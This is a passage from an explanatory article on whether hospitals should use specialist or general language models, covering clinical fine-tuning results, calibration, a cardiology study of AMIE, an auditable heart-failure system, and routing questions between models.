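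| Prediction | Llama-3.2-1B: before / after | Lang1-1B: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 56% / 72% | 48% / 77% |
| Death in hospital | 62% / 95% | 56% / 96% |
| Length of stay | 49% / 73% | 55% / 77% |
| Burden of chronic illness | 52% / 88% | 54% / 90% |
| Refusal by the insurer | 38% / 85% | 43% / 87% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the hospital's labelled records, and the general model gained nearly as much from it as Lang1 did. Pretraining on clinical notes added one to five points here and helped more when labelled examples were few. Jiang and colleagues estimate that training Lang1-1B cost about $180,000. A hospital could first try fine-tuning an open general model on its own records, which is cheaper.

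Jiang and colleagues plotted Lang1's predicted probabilities against actual outcomes and described the tuned models as well calibrated. But they showed no such plot for a general model, so the study doesn't show whether specialisation improved calibration. Good calibration is also easy to achieve for rare events. Fewer than 2% of the patients died in hospital, so a model that gave everyone a 2% risk would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying patients at higher risk. The models also had no option to abstain.

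A fixed scope is an advantage in this kind of work. If software receives only discharge notes and returns only a readmission risk, its performance on other tasks doesn't matter. But the same model can fail badly if someone reuses it for a neighbouring task. When Lang1-1B was tuned to predict insurers' refusals, its AUROC for deaths in hospital fell from 56% to 30%, so it usually gave patients who survived a higher risk of death than it gave patients who died. Tuning on all five tasks together avoided this, with AUROCs of 95% for deaths and 88% for refusals. Buyers should therefore also test the model on neighbouring tasks that staff might try.

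Deep subspecialties are another plausible case, because few doctors have the expertise. In *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2024) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, on 204 patients from a clinic for inherited heart disease. Subspecialists, who did not know which assessments were AMIE's, preferred them to those of three general cardiologists on five of ten criteria and had no clear preference on the others. However, AMIE made clinically significant errors more often than the cardiologists. When the cardiologists could see AMIE's assessment, their own improved in 63.7% of cases and got worse in 3.4%.

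These results support giving general cardiologists specialist help, but they don't show that the help has to come from a specialist model, because O'Sullivan and colleagues did not test a general one. Google had already fine-tuned AMIE on medical questions and conversations, but the researchers adapted it to inherited heart disease without further fine-tuning. They used nine patient cases, a web search and a step in which the model criticised and revised its draft. A buyer could try these methods with a general model.

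The cardiology study's methods include no measure of calibration. The cardiologists and AMIE did have to state whether they had enough information for a diagnosis, so comparing those answers with their errors would have been a simple test of calibration. A later randomised trial, described in CenterWatch's *Large Language Models To Improve the Quality of Care of Cardiology Patients*, compares cardiologists with and without access to a language model. Like the cardiology study, it has no group that would separate the effect of a specialist model from that of a general one.

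Specialist systems can also be easier to audit, if their developers design them for it. Atman Health, which has US government funding, is building a system to adjust heart-failure drugs. According to DAIC's *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (2026), a language model reads the records and talks to patients, but a separate engine with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria makes the decisions. The engine records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. If the language model misreads a kidney test, the engine will apply its rules to the wrong number, though a reviewer could trace the mistake. The company has announced no clinical results, and applying rules consistently does not guarantee correct recommendations.

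Wasi argues in *Position* that biomedical language processing needs specialisation, partly because some medical errors do far more harm than others and partly because people need to be able to interpret a system for it to be useful. When errors can do serious harm, good calibration matters more, since users need to know which answers to check. But the severity of errors is not in itself a reason to choose a specialist. In the invented example, treating errors as more harmful favoured the general model, because most of the added harm came from the specialist's confident answers to questions outside its specialty. Wasi's argument is stronger for tools with an enforced scope and decisions that people can inspect than for models that only have specialised training.

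### Routing questions between systems

A buyer can use more than one system. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. He chooses by type of question rather than by field, and software called a router can make this kind of choice automatically.

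Suppose 10% of the questions in the earlier example fall outside the field. The cost per 100 questions is 58.6 with the specialist alone and 54.5 with the general model alone. A perfect router, which sends each question to the system with the lower expected cost, would reduce this to 40.1. If the router sent 20% of the outside questions to the specialist and 10% of the questions within the field to the general model, the cost would be 45.2, still well below either system alone.

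Misrouting a question from the specialist's field to the general model adds 0.16 on average, while misrouting an outside question to the specialist adds 1.85. The router should therefore choose the specialist only if the probability that the question belongs to its field is above 92%, which is the 8% break-even point applied to a single question.

The router's own confidence has to be well calibrated. Suppose it gives a group of questions a 95% probability of being in the specialist's field, but only 80% of them are. It will send them all to the specialist, for a loss of 83 per 100 questions, when the general model's loss would have been 59.

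Misrouted questions are also unlikely to be typical. Whether a hospital may disclose a patient's HIV status is a legal question full of medical words, so a router could easily send it to a medical model. That model might give a fluent answer about HIV but get the law wrong. The near-domain questions from the buyer's test are therefore the best for testing a router.

A simpler design sends every question to the specialist first and uses the general system only for those the specialist declines. In the example this would hardly help, because the specialist declines five of every 100 outside questions and gets 55 wrong. Another design sends each question to both systems and uses the more confident answer, but this favours the more overconfident system, which was the medical model in the comparison by Keng and Sun. Rescaling each system's confidence scores with results from the buyer's test would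 make them easier to compare, though only for the kinds of question in the test.

If the buyer can afford to run both systems on every question, a disagreement between them is a reason to ask a person. Agreement is a weaker reason to trust the answer, particularly when one model was derived from the other, because both may have learned the same mistake.
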